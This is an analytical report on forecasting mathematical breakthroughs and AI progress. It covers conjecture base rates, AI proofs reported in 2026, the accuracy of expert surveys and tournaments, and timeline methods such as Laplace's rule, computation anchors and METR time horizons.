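Counting all the cases avoids this problem. Bergal tried this for the research group AI Impacts in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*. The group listed the conjectures it found on Wikipedia, with the years they were proposed and settled, and updated the list in 2020. It analysed them with a method that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. An open conjecture counts as having lasted at least until now, so the unsolved ones stay in the sample. About half of the conjectures were still open 100 years after they were proposed, and those continued to be settled at roughly the same rate.

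A half-life of 100 years gives these chances that someone settles a given conjecture:

within a year: 1 − 2^(−1/100) ≈ 0.7%

within ten years: 1 − 2^(−10/100) ≈ 6.7%

The curve that fits the data best has a half-life of 117 years, which would lower the figures to 0.6% and 5.8%. Bergal warns that the list contains only conjectures that people remember. An old conjecture may be more likely to be famous if someone solved it, which would make the estimated half-life too short. Conjectures also become famous for being hard, which would make the estimate too long.

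*On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) had analysed a similar list of 144 conjectures, 84 of them still open. It estimated that conjectures are proved at a constant rate of 1% a year, with an average wait of 100 years. A few conjectures last for centuries and pull the average up, so the half-life is only 69 years. This is faster than AI Impacts' figure, although the number 100 appears in both.

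Hisano and Sornette wanted to check a forecast in *New Scientist*, which had looked at 18 solved problems and given a 50% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. Readers objected that the sample left out every problem that was still open. Their own estimate was 41%, which also looks too high. They say they allowed for growth in the number of mathematicians, but a constant 1% chance per year gives 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook stated the problem precisely, to 2024. By 2012, 41 of those years had already passed without a solution, and the same annual chance over the remaining 12 years gives 11%.

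A different rule uses only a conjecture's age. If someone comes across a conjecture at a random moment, when it is *t* years old, the chance that it stays open for at least *x* more years is *t*/(*t* + *x*). Lipton (2019), in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, shows that this conflicts with a constant 1% for any conjecture more than 87 years old, because long survival is a sign of difficulty under the age rule but makes no difference under a constant rate. The age rule can mislead because people often hear of a problem when it is new, so the moment isn't random. Lipton's co-author Ken Regan first heard of P versus NP when it was eight years old, and the rule would have given a 75% chance of a solution by 2003.

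### The conjectures that fell in 2026

AI settled all five conjectures below in 2026. The last column gives the chance the age rule would have assigned to each at the start of the year. The half-life gives 0.7% for each.

| Conjecture | Subject | Posed | Result | Chance from age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | How prime numbers are spread out | 1859 | True | 0.6% |
| Jacobian conjecture | When certain algebraic maps can be reversed | 1939 | False in three or more dimensions | 1.1% |
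| Unit distance conjecture | How often points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart | 1946 | False | 1.2% |
| Local smoothing conjecture | How sharply waves can focus | 1991 | True | 2.8% |
| Unique Games Conjecture | How hard it is to find approximate solutions | 2002 | True | 4.0% |

If the five conjectures were independent, the half-life would imply a chance of about one in 60 billion of settling them all in one year. That number is worthless as a test because it covers only conjectures that were settled. A fair test would list all the notable conjectures that were open on 1 January 2026 and count how many were still open at the end of the year. The expected number of solutions depends heavily on the length of the list. The half-life would imply 0.6 solutions a year if the list contained the 84 conjectures that Hisano and Sornette counted as open, and seven if it contained 1,000. Five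 solutions would be far more than expected in the first case and slightly fewer in the second.

In 2000, before AI could solve such problems, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven "Millennium" problems. The half-life implied about one solution by the end of 2025, and there was one, Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. In 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids, in September, and Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recounts. If each of the six remaining problems had a 0.7% chance of being solved in a given year, the chance of two or more being solved in one year was about 1 in 1,400. Six is a small sample, and AI companies had strong reasons to work on famous problems,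 but the list was not chosen with hindsight.

The problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős make a longer list, which Thomas Bloom began collecting on a website in 2023. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, a Google DeepMind team reported in May 2026 that its agent had solved 9 of the 353 open problems it tried, or 2.5%. This rate is hard to compare with the half-life, because Erdős problems are not as hard as the average famous conjecture. During 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, before AI was solving many of them, 111 problems on the site changed from open to solved, although some of those changes only recorded rediscovered old proofs.

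Even with a longer list of open problems, the old rate of 0.7% solved a year could hardly account for the results of late 2026. OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October. At the old rate, mathematicians would need about 100,000 open problems to produce that many in a year. Many of the 706 must have been easier than the conjectures on AI Impacts' list, but even a rate ten times higher would require about 10,000 problems.

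The half-life failed because it measured how fast human mathematicians worked, and in 2026 they were no longer doing all the work. If the work goes *k* times as fast, the chance of settling a conjecture within a year becomes 1 − 2^(−*k*/100). A tenfold speed-up raises it from 0.7% to 6.7%, and a hundredfold speed-up to 50%. Settling two of six Millennium problems in a year corresponds to a *k* of about 58, though with so few problems the true value could be several times higher or lower. Hisano and Sornette had warned that the process was not stable even before AI, because the number of conjectures had grown by about 2% a year along with the world's population.

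Anyone who wanted to forecast mathematics in January 2026 therefore had to forecast AI first. Within weeks, in a test called First Proof, eleven mathematicians picked ten minor results they had proved but not published, and gave AI companies a week to prove them. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that the models of OpenAI and Google together solved as many as eight, at least partially. The best public models had solved two. A forecaster who looked only at public models would have badly underestimated *k*.

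A new base rate taken from the autumn of 2026 would be no more reliable. It could be too low, because AI may keep improving, or too high, because AI may have already solved the problems that suited it best.

### Guessing the answer

Mathematicians often have firm opinions about what a proof will show, even when they can't say when it will come. They generally expect the Riemann hypothesis to be proved true. They also generally believed the unit distance conjecture, but an OpenAI model found a counterexample using tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem.

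Many researchers correctly predicted that there were faster methods of matrix multiplication than the known ones, but they were wrong about how fast the best one could be. The method taught in schools for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*³ steps. Researchers write the number of steps for the best possible method as *n*^ω, and over decades they lowered the known upper limit on ω from 3 to about 2.37. It can't be lower than 2, because just writing down the answer takes *n*² steps, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that it is 9/4, or 2.25. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* lists this among the month's shocks.

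The same autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic also disproved the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that for some problems a computer can do little better than try nearly every possible answer. Hundreds of studies had relied on it. In AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis with Russell Impagliazzo, said he was surprised. Ryan Williams of MIT said he felt vindicated because he had publicly doubted it for years.

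Williams is also unusual in giving only 80% to the claim that P does not equal NP. Fortnow thought the remaining 20% should be close to zero. He argued in 2018 that the vast majority of theorems had gone the way people expected, and that complexity theory had seen no major surprise since the early 1990s. Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 74* lists three large earlier surprises, questions on which most theorists had held a view that turned out to be false. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis ended the run without major surprises that Fortnow had described. It does not show that 80% is a better number than 99%, since a theorist can be wrong about one hypothesis and right about the other.

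Hemaspaandra's column also contains the 2012 poll that Aaronson answered, and some of the other predictions in that poll can now be checked. Paul Beame expected someone to find, within a decade, an algorithm that would beat the limits set by the Unique Games Conjecture. No one did, and in October 2026 OpenAI proved the conjecture. David Barrington expected a proof by 2020 that randomness does not help computers with very little memory to solve a certain class of problems. OpenAI proved a stronger version of this in the same month, six years after his deadline.

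### How near the answers looked

In July 2025, after an AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt asked whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "clearly on the horizon" and answered "Obviously not", but the proof came 16 months later.

Litt (2025) gave no probability or date, so his statement can't be scored. Someone who put the chance of a proof by the end of 2026 at 1%, or even at 30%, could have agreed that it was not *clearly* on the horizon. The statement is also easy to quote unfairly, because he qualified it. He listed obstacles to good research by AI, such as planning over long periods and a lack of training data, but said that he did not claim to know which ones mattered and that some or all of them might be solved soon. Still, he seems to have expected slower progress than he got. He said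 that the First Proof results were better than he had expected, and he lost a bet about the Riemann hypothesis.

Forecasts with numbers or dates did badly too. Zvi reports that the Metaculus forecast for an answer to the Riemann hypothesis was the 2040s in July and 2035 just before the announcement, though some people had not updated their forecasts. Thirty-five days before the proof, the mathematician Terence Tao thought the problem needed something beyond current AI and suggested 2050. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. That was well above the base rate, since the half-life gives about 4% for a whole year with at most six problems open. One event doesn't show that 10% was unreasonable.

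Claude did much worse, with a log score of 7.6 compared with 2.3 for the superforecasters on their slightly easier question. It put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05% and described anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. The half-life gives about 0.08% for 40 days, so Claude's answer was close to a base rate that no longer applied. The answer also didn't account for the fact that someone had suddenly asked the question, a clue most people would have noticed.

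Opinions about when P versus NP will be settled have followed recent news. In 2002, 62% of the theorists in the first poll expected an answer before 2100, and 17% expected one before 2020. After ten years without a breakthrough, the share expecting an answer before 2100 had fallen to 53%. In November 2026, the chance of an answer before 2028 implied by a prediction market's price rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. Zvi thought this was an overreaction, but also that 5% had been too low.

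In the same week, OpenAI and Anthropic published competing proofs about a mathematical problem related to P versus NP, which many computer scientists had considered well out of reach, according to Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026). Aaronson, who in 2012 could not say whether a proof of P ≠ NP would take decades or millennia, wrote on 25 November that he now felt "in my bones" that one was not far away. Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP, but he sees no good approach to proving it. In December he stood by an old prediction that he would not see a proof in his lifetime, whether from a person or a machine.

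Aaronson bases his forecast on how quickly neighbouring problems have been solved, and Fortnow bases his on the lack of a known approach to P versus NP. The lack of a known approach was a poor guide to how soon the Riemann hypothesis would be proved. In March 2026 Tao said that it would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas, and the proof came eight months later. But the problems solved first may have been the easiest for AI, in which case the autumn's pace is weaker evidence about P versus NP than Aaronson hopes. A proof next year would show that Fortnow was wrong, but Aaronson gave no date, so it is unclear how many years without a proof would count against him.

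## How well have experts predicted the progress of AI?

The pace of AI surprised many mathematicians in 2026, but the founders of AI research had expected progress to be faster than it was. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped write one of the first AI programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

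In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Many put it 15 to 25 years away, whatever year they were made in. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' dates looked much like everyone else's, but Katja Grace of AI Impacts traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and they agreed with her. Published predictions are a poor sample of expert opinion because researchers who expect something dramatic have more reason to publish. Grace has tried to get a better sample by surveying large numbers of researchers every few years.

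### Two wordings, two dates

The surveys, sent to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences, had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe two questions that should have had nearly the same answer. One asked about "high-level machine intelligence", reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other about "full automation of labor", reached when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

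An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Yet the respondents always expected machines to take much longer to do every occupation than every task. The table gives the year by which they thought each had a 50% chance of happening. The figures for the latest wave, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

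| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and her colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after several others about particular jobs, including one in which people had to name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought of such a job may well give a later date for automating all occupations.

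A second difference in wording affected the forecasts. Half the respondents gave the years by which the chance of a milestone being reached would be 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would be reached within a fixed number of years. In 2023 the first group's answers put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence at 2040, and the second group's put it at 2057.

Grace and colleagues count both effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. They also point out that averaging many poor guesses can still produce a good estimate. Averaging helps when some people guess too high and others too low, but not when the wording pushes nearly everyone's guess in the same direction.

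Experts' predicted dates have also moved in ways that are hard to explain by news about AI. In 2019, another team resurveyed people who had answered in 2016. Their combined date for high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), although little had happened in those three years to suggest such a delay. Researchers whom the team contacted for the first time gave a date of 2060.

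Most respondents are not specialists in this kind of question. In 2023 only 7.6% said they had thought a great deal about when such machines would arrive. The sample may also miss some of the best-informed people. Only 10% of those invited in 2024 replied, and Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the survey draws its names from.

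### Laundry, essays and Angry Birds

Nobody can yet check the predicted dates for human-level AI, but the surveys also covered narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a good history essay for school. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander checked which of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey AI could do by 2023. He reports that the researchers surveyed had been too optimistic about six and too pessimistic about six. Only one result fell outside their 90% range. AI had not beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, which they had been sure it would do by then.

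*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* gives the same forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. Multiplying all the researchers' predicted waiting times by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing them by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29. So the forecasts had no obvious bias towards early or late dates, but they were only slightly better than always saying 50%, and how much better depended on the grading. For example, the forum post counted writing a good school essay as not yet done, but Alexander thought that AI could already do it, and counting it as done would have changed the score to 0.24.

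The Angry Birds forecast is also hard to grade because the survey asked when a task would be "feasible", meaning that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to. AI may have failed to beat the best players only because no laboratory had seriously tried.

The 2022 survey asked about the same tasks, but its predictions were much worse. All nine tasks that Alexander counted as done came earlier than the researchers expected, and they had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of coming so early. Some had been done before the survey. For example, an AI beat top poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected this in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and could do five more of the tasks, which the researchers had put between four and ten years away. The researchers also predicted the order of the tasks poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to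 0.2 between the expected and actual order.

Alexander suspects that the researchers were picking a number of years that sounded right for an easy, medium or hard problem. If so, they would give roughly the same number whenever someone asked, and their predicted dates would have moved about six years later in the six years between the surveys. The typical date moved three years later, which partly supports his suspicion. The success of the 2016 survey may then have been partly luck, because a wait of six or seven years happened to end just as language models became good.

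The largest errors were in mathematics. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top journals in 2066, and in 2022 they expected this in 2037. The 2023 survey added a harder task, solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium problem, without further human help. In the combined forecast, this came after high-level machine intelligence, which was expected in 2047. AI solved two Millennium problems in 2026. A strict grader might reject the Riemann proof because a mathematician worked on it with Claude, but the forecast would still look at least 20 years too late if any of that year's other proofs qualified.

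Experienced forecasters also seem to find AI harder to predict than other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. It compared the site's forecasts with a simple formula based only on how often something has happened so far. The site's forecasts beat the formula by 1.25 points across all questions but by only 0.88 on the AI questions, which may just have been harder.

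### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general answered the same questions. The tournament ran in four stages between June and October. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with people from their own group, then discussed them in mixed teams, and finally considered another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. Many questions would be settled too late for anyone to collect a prize, so on those the organisers rewarded participants for predicting other participants' answers.

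By the middle of 2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The table shows the probabilities the two groups had given to what AI achieved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The first three rows are standard tests for language models.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
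| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' log score was 3.8 and the experts' was 2.5 (lower is better). A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.7. The experts did better on all four questions, but anyone who in 2022 underestimated how much language models would improve was likely to get all of them wrong, so the four results are not independent evidence of skill.

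The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies, so they were not cautious about technology in general. Superforecasters predicted that green hydrogen would cost $4.50 a kilogram by 2024 and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The participants also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat a rule that assumed no change, or one that continued the recent trend. The median forecast of the whole group was much more accurate than individual forecasts. It probably beat the no-change rule but did not beat the trend rule.

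The rules had some advantages, because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. "No change" would have been badly wrong about all four AI results, so its good average must come from questions on other subjects.

The organisers had also hoped that accuracy on the 38 questions would show whose views about the distant future to trust, but it had almost no correlation with beliefs about any of the long-run risks, including extinction. This is a weak test, because the participant groups differed little in accuracy and luck can greatly affect scores on 38 questions about several subjects. More answers will come in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

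### One year ahead

Forecasts for 2025 were much better. Around the start of the year, 421 people told the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, what they expected the best scores on five tests to be by the end of the year. The results below are from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. A RE-Bench score of 1 means that an AI matches the human experts whose work sets the standard.

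| Test | Best score at the end of 2024 | Median forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four tests with percentage scores, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 30. The worst miss was on Cybench. Some forecasters had not looked at the trend, and others thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores because these would suggest the models were good at hacking.

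The comparison with the tournament isn't quite fair, because the 421 were forecasting one year ahead rather than three. They were also mostly followers of the AI Digest, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. But those who expected it later predicted the scores just as well, so a habit of expecting fast progress doesn't seem to explain the group's accuracy. This again suggests that short-run accuracy is a poor guide to long-run views. Even this group underestimated how quickly AI companies would grow, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, when the actual figure was about $30 billion.

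### The expert panel's first answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel is only about a year old, but events have already settled one of its long-range questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. The experts disagreed widely, with about a quarter putting the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

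The event happened about 14 years before the 2040 deadline. The median expert, who gave it a 60% chance, has a Brier score of 0.16, while someone who said 81% scores 0.04 and someone who said 30% scores 0.49. These scores don't account for timing. A 60% chance by 2040, spread evenly over the years, is about 6% a year, so most of the panel must have been surprised that it happened within about a year.

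The panel has also forecast a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR times how long skilled people take to do various software tasks, then finds the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was an hour and a half. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That exceeded the public's forecast and was about 18 minutes short of the experts', with nearly eight months of the year left.

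Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year would have meant doubling about every seven months. That is close to the average pace METR had found for the years up to early 2025. The panel's forecast therefore looks like a sensible continuation of that trend, but by 2026 progress was faster.

### Do the errors run in one direction?

Todd (2026) concludes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that almost everyone expected AI to improve more slowly than it did over the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI researchers did somewhat better. AI also outpaced the projections he had made in March 2025 by extrapolating existing trends. The main exceptions were the heads of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. Events they predicted within six months usually took between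 six and 18 months.

Other public predictions have failed by a wider margin. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades prominent claims about AI, and had settled five by September 2026. Four were wrong, including Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five claims are a tiny sample, and people remember claims partly because they are extreme, but these failures are still a reason not to assume that every AI forecast is too cautious.

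Whether experts' forecasts were too early or too late has depended on who made them and when. Simon's forecasts were far too early, those made by researchers in 2016 were about right on average, and those made in 2022 were too late. A forecaster who had studied Simon's failure and learned to discount optimism would have done badly in 2022. Someone who now moves every forecast earlier to correct for the errors of the past four years is predicting that progress will keep beating expectations.

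### Have forecasters learned?

Superforecasters seem to have changed their minds. In 2022 they expected slower progress than the experts on all four AI questions. By spring 2026 their median date for an AI that could succeed at eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, while the experts' was 2030. The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040, both then and nine months earlier, using Nate Silver's scale for technologies, on which electricity and agriculture are one level apart. Among people who answered both times, superforecasters raised their average rating by 0.39 of a level and experts by 0.20.

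This was a move in the right direction, but the METR forecasts show that it wasn't enough. Even people who expect very fast progress were surprised. In November the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, looked at METR's new estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) called the acceleration very unexpected.

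The forecasters who improved had adjusted their predictions to the speed of past progress, but then the speed changed again. Practice helps forecasters most when they answer the same kind of question repeatedly under similar conditions, as weather forecasters do. AI forecasters get new results every few months, but each set comes from a period when AI was less able to help build its successors.

### AI as a forecaster

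Professional human forecasters beat AI forecasting programs in all four quarterly contests from the summer of 2024 to the summer of 2025, although one of the wins was small enough to be chance. The programs showed no sign of catching up, even though AI models might learn faster than people because they can read far more and answer thousands of questions a day. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the programs trailed by 11 points in the first contest and by 20 in the last, and that professionals were still ahead of every individual program on a more recent ranking.

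Several research teams have nevertheless reported that AI forecasts as well as superforecasters. The post casts doubt on these results because many of the teams tested their models on questions whose answers were already known. If a model has been exposed, even indirectly, to news of an election result, its answer is no longer a forecast.

ForecastBench, a running comparison by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids this by asking about events that haven't happened yet. But Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of the questions have answers so far, and that these are mostly short-range questions about regular data series. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in finding fault, but its objection is sound. Skill at predicting next month's figures may not carry over to a new kind of event, such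 as the Riemann proof that Claude failed to foresee.

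## How are dates for transformative AI estimated?

Most researchers in those surveys gave a date without showing how they reached it. Other forecasters publish a calculation, so readers can see which inputs the answer depends on. The simplest calculation is a one-line formula that uses only the age of the field, and the most elaborate ones simulate AI speeding up its own development.

### Counting the years without success

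In the 18th century the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only how often it has risen before. The same reasoning works for something that has never happened. After N attempts that all failed, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1/(N + 2) chance of success, so its chance of failure is (N + 1)/(N + 2). If it does fail, the chance of failure on the attempt after that is (N + 2)/(N + 3), and so on. Multiplying m of these fractions cancels everything except (N + 1)/(N + m + 1). The chance of at least one success in the next m attempts is therefore

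m/(N + m + 1)

AI research got its name at a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. If each year since then counts as a failed attempt, N = 70 and the chance of transformative AI in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%. The age rule for conjectures gives almost the same answer, 10/80.

The result depends heavily on when the count starts. Someone who thinks serious attempts began in 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, counts only 14 failures and gets a 40% chance for the next decade. The rule also gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, which would have been absurd in 1956. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy dealt with this in 2021 by starting from a much lower chance, such as 1 in 300. The formula then becomes m/(N + m + 299), and the chance for the next decade, counting from 1956, drops to 2.6%.

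A worse problem is that Laplace's rule doesn't account for any evidence of progress. It gave a 20% chance of transformative AI within ten years in 1996 and gives 12% now, even though AI has since begun to write software and prove famous conjectures. A forecaster can start from the rule and adjust for progress, but the adjustment will determine most of the final estimate.

### Comparing computers with brains

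In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone would be able to afford enough computation to train a transformative AI. Her calculation used four inputs: how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods, how fast better methods would reduce that amount, how fast computation would get cheaper, and how much someone would be willing to spend.

The last three have trends that people can measure. Cotra used biology to estimate the first, the amount of computation needed for training. A human brain may do the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second, and someone aged 32 has lived for about 10^9 seconds, so growing up takes roughly 10^24 operations. That would be enough if a machine could learn as efficiently as a child. Her highest estimate was that training might take as much computation as all the nervous systems in the history of evolution, about 10^41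 operations. She also made several estimates in between, based on how much training a neural network of the brain's size might need, and gave each estimate a weight.

The weights strongly affect the forecast date. Suppose the price of computation and the amount needed both halve every two and a half years, while spending doubles every two years, which is close to what Cotra assumed for the early decades. The computation developers can afford, relative to the amount needed, then grows tenfold about every two and a half years. The childhood and evolution estimates differ by 17 factors of ten, so the dates they imply are more than 40 years apart.

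Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had decided that AI able to automate AI research would be transformative enough and would take less training. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research.

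Earlier comparisons with the brain also produced dates that passed without transformative AI. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need to do 10 trillion operations a second to match a brain, and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010. They reached it several years early, but nobody knew how to make them think. By Epoch AI's estimate, training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 20 times as much computation as a human brain does during childhood, yet GPT-4 was not transformative. These comparisons can suggest when a developer will have enough computing power, but not how long it will take to find methods that use it well.

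### Extrapolating the length of tasks

METR's method starts from what AI models can already do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The panel forecasts described earlier used the stricter 80% time horizon.

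If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, anyone can calculate when it will reach a given target:

date = now + doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. By early 2026 it was growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, according to *METR Time Horizons*. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) would already take up a large share of the computing budget and could no longer grow so fast.

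The table applies both doubling times to an imaginary model that has a horizon of 16 hours, or two working days, in December 2026.

| Target | Doublings needed | Date if doubling takes 7 months | Date if doubling takes 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (160 hours) | 3.3 | November 2028 | December 2027 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | January 2031 | January 2029 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | December 2032 | January 2030 |

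The answers span five years, and nobody knows which row to use. The AI Futures Project used to extrapolate from METR's measure to predict when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had huge weaknesses. They could not say how long a time horizon such an AI would need, or whether any finite horizon would be long enough.

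Errors in the current horizon matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for people differing in speed and sometimes failing a task. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, which would move the dates in the table by only four to eight months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, METR may have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, a possibility that remains untested. If so, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time would be wrong too.

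Doubling the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling, so this is less of a problem when extrapolating from today's longer horizons.

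The measure is harder to use on today's best models. If a model completes nearly every task in the set, its success rate would fall to 50% only on tasks longer than any METR has tested, so METR has no results to show at what length that happens. To add longer tasks, METR would have to find skilled people willing to spend weeks on each one. The title of METR's latest update begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and goes on to warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

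Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. A computer has to be able to grade them, so they tend to be tidier than what employees do. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work than METR's trend suggests. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Workplace data are also biased, because they cover only the tasks that employees chose to give to AI. Still, for forecasting when AI will replace researchers, success on researchers' real work matters more than success on test problems.

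### When AI speeds up AI research

The formula for task length assumes a constant doubling time, but that time will probably shrink if AI does more and more of the research that improves AI. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automating this research compresses many years of progress into months.

Suppose research becomes 1.5 times as fast after each step of progress, where a step is what a year's work at the old pace would achieve. The first step takes 12 months, the next takes 8, the one after that 5.3, and so on. However many steps there are, together they take less than 12/(1 − 1/1.5) = 36 months. Real progress can't be infinite, but it could go a very long way before something stops it.

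Research also tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas. If each step needs 1.3 times as much work as the last, it takes 1.3/1.5, or 87%, as long. Progress still speeds up, but the same endless series of steps now takes seven and a half years. If each step needs 1.5 times as much work, progress stays at its old pace, and above 1.5 it slows down. A small disagreement about how fast research gets harder can therefore determine whether a model predicts an explosion of progress.

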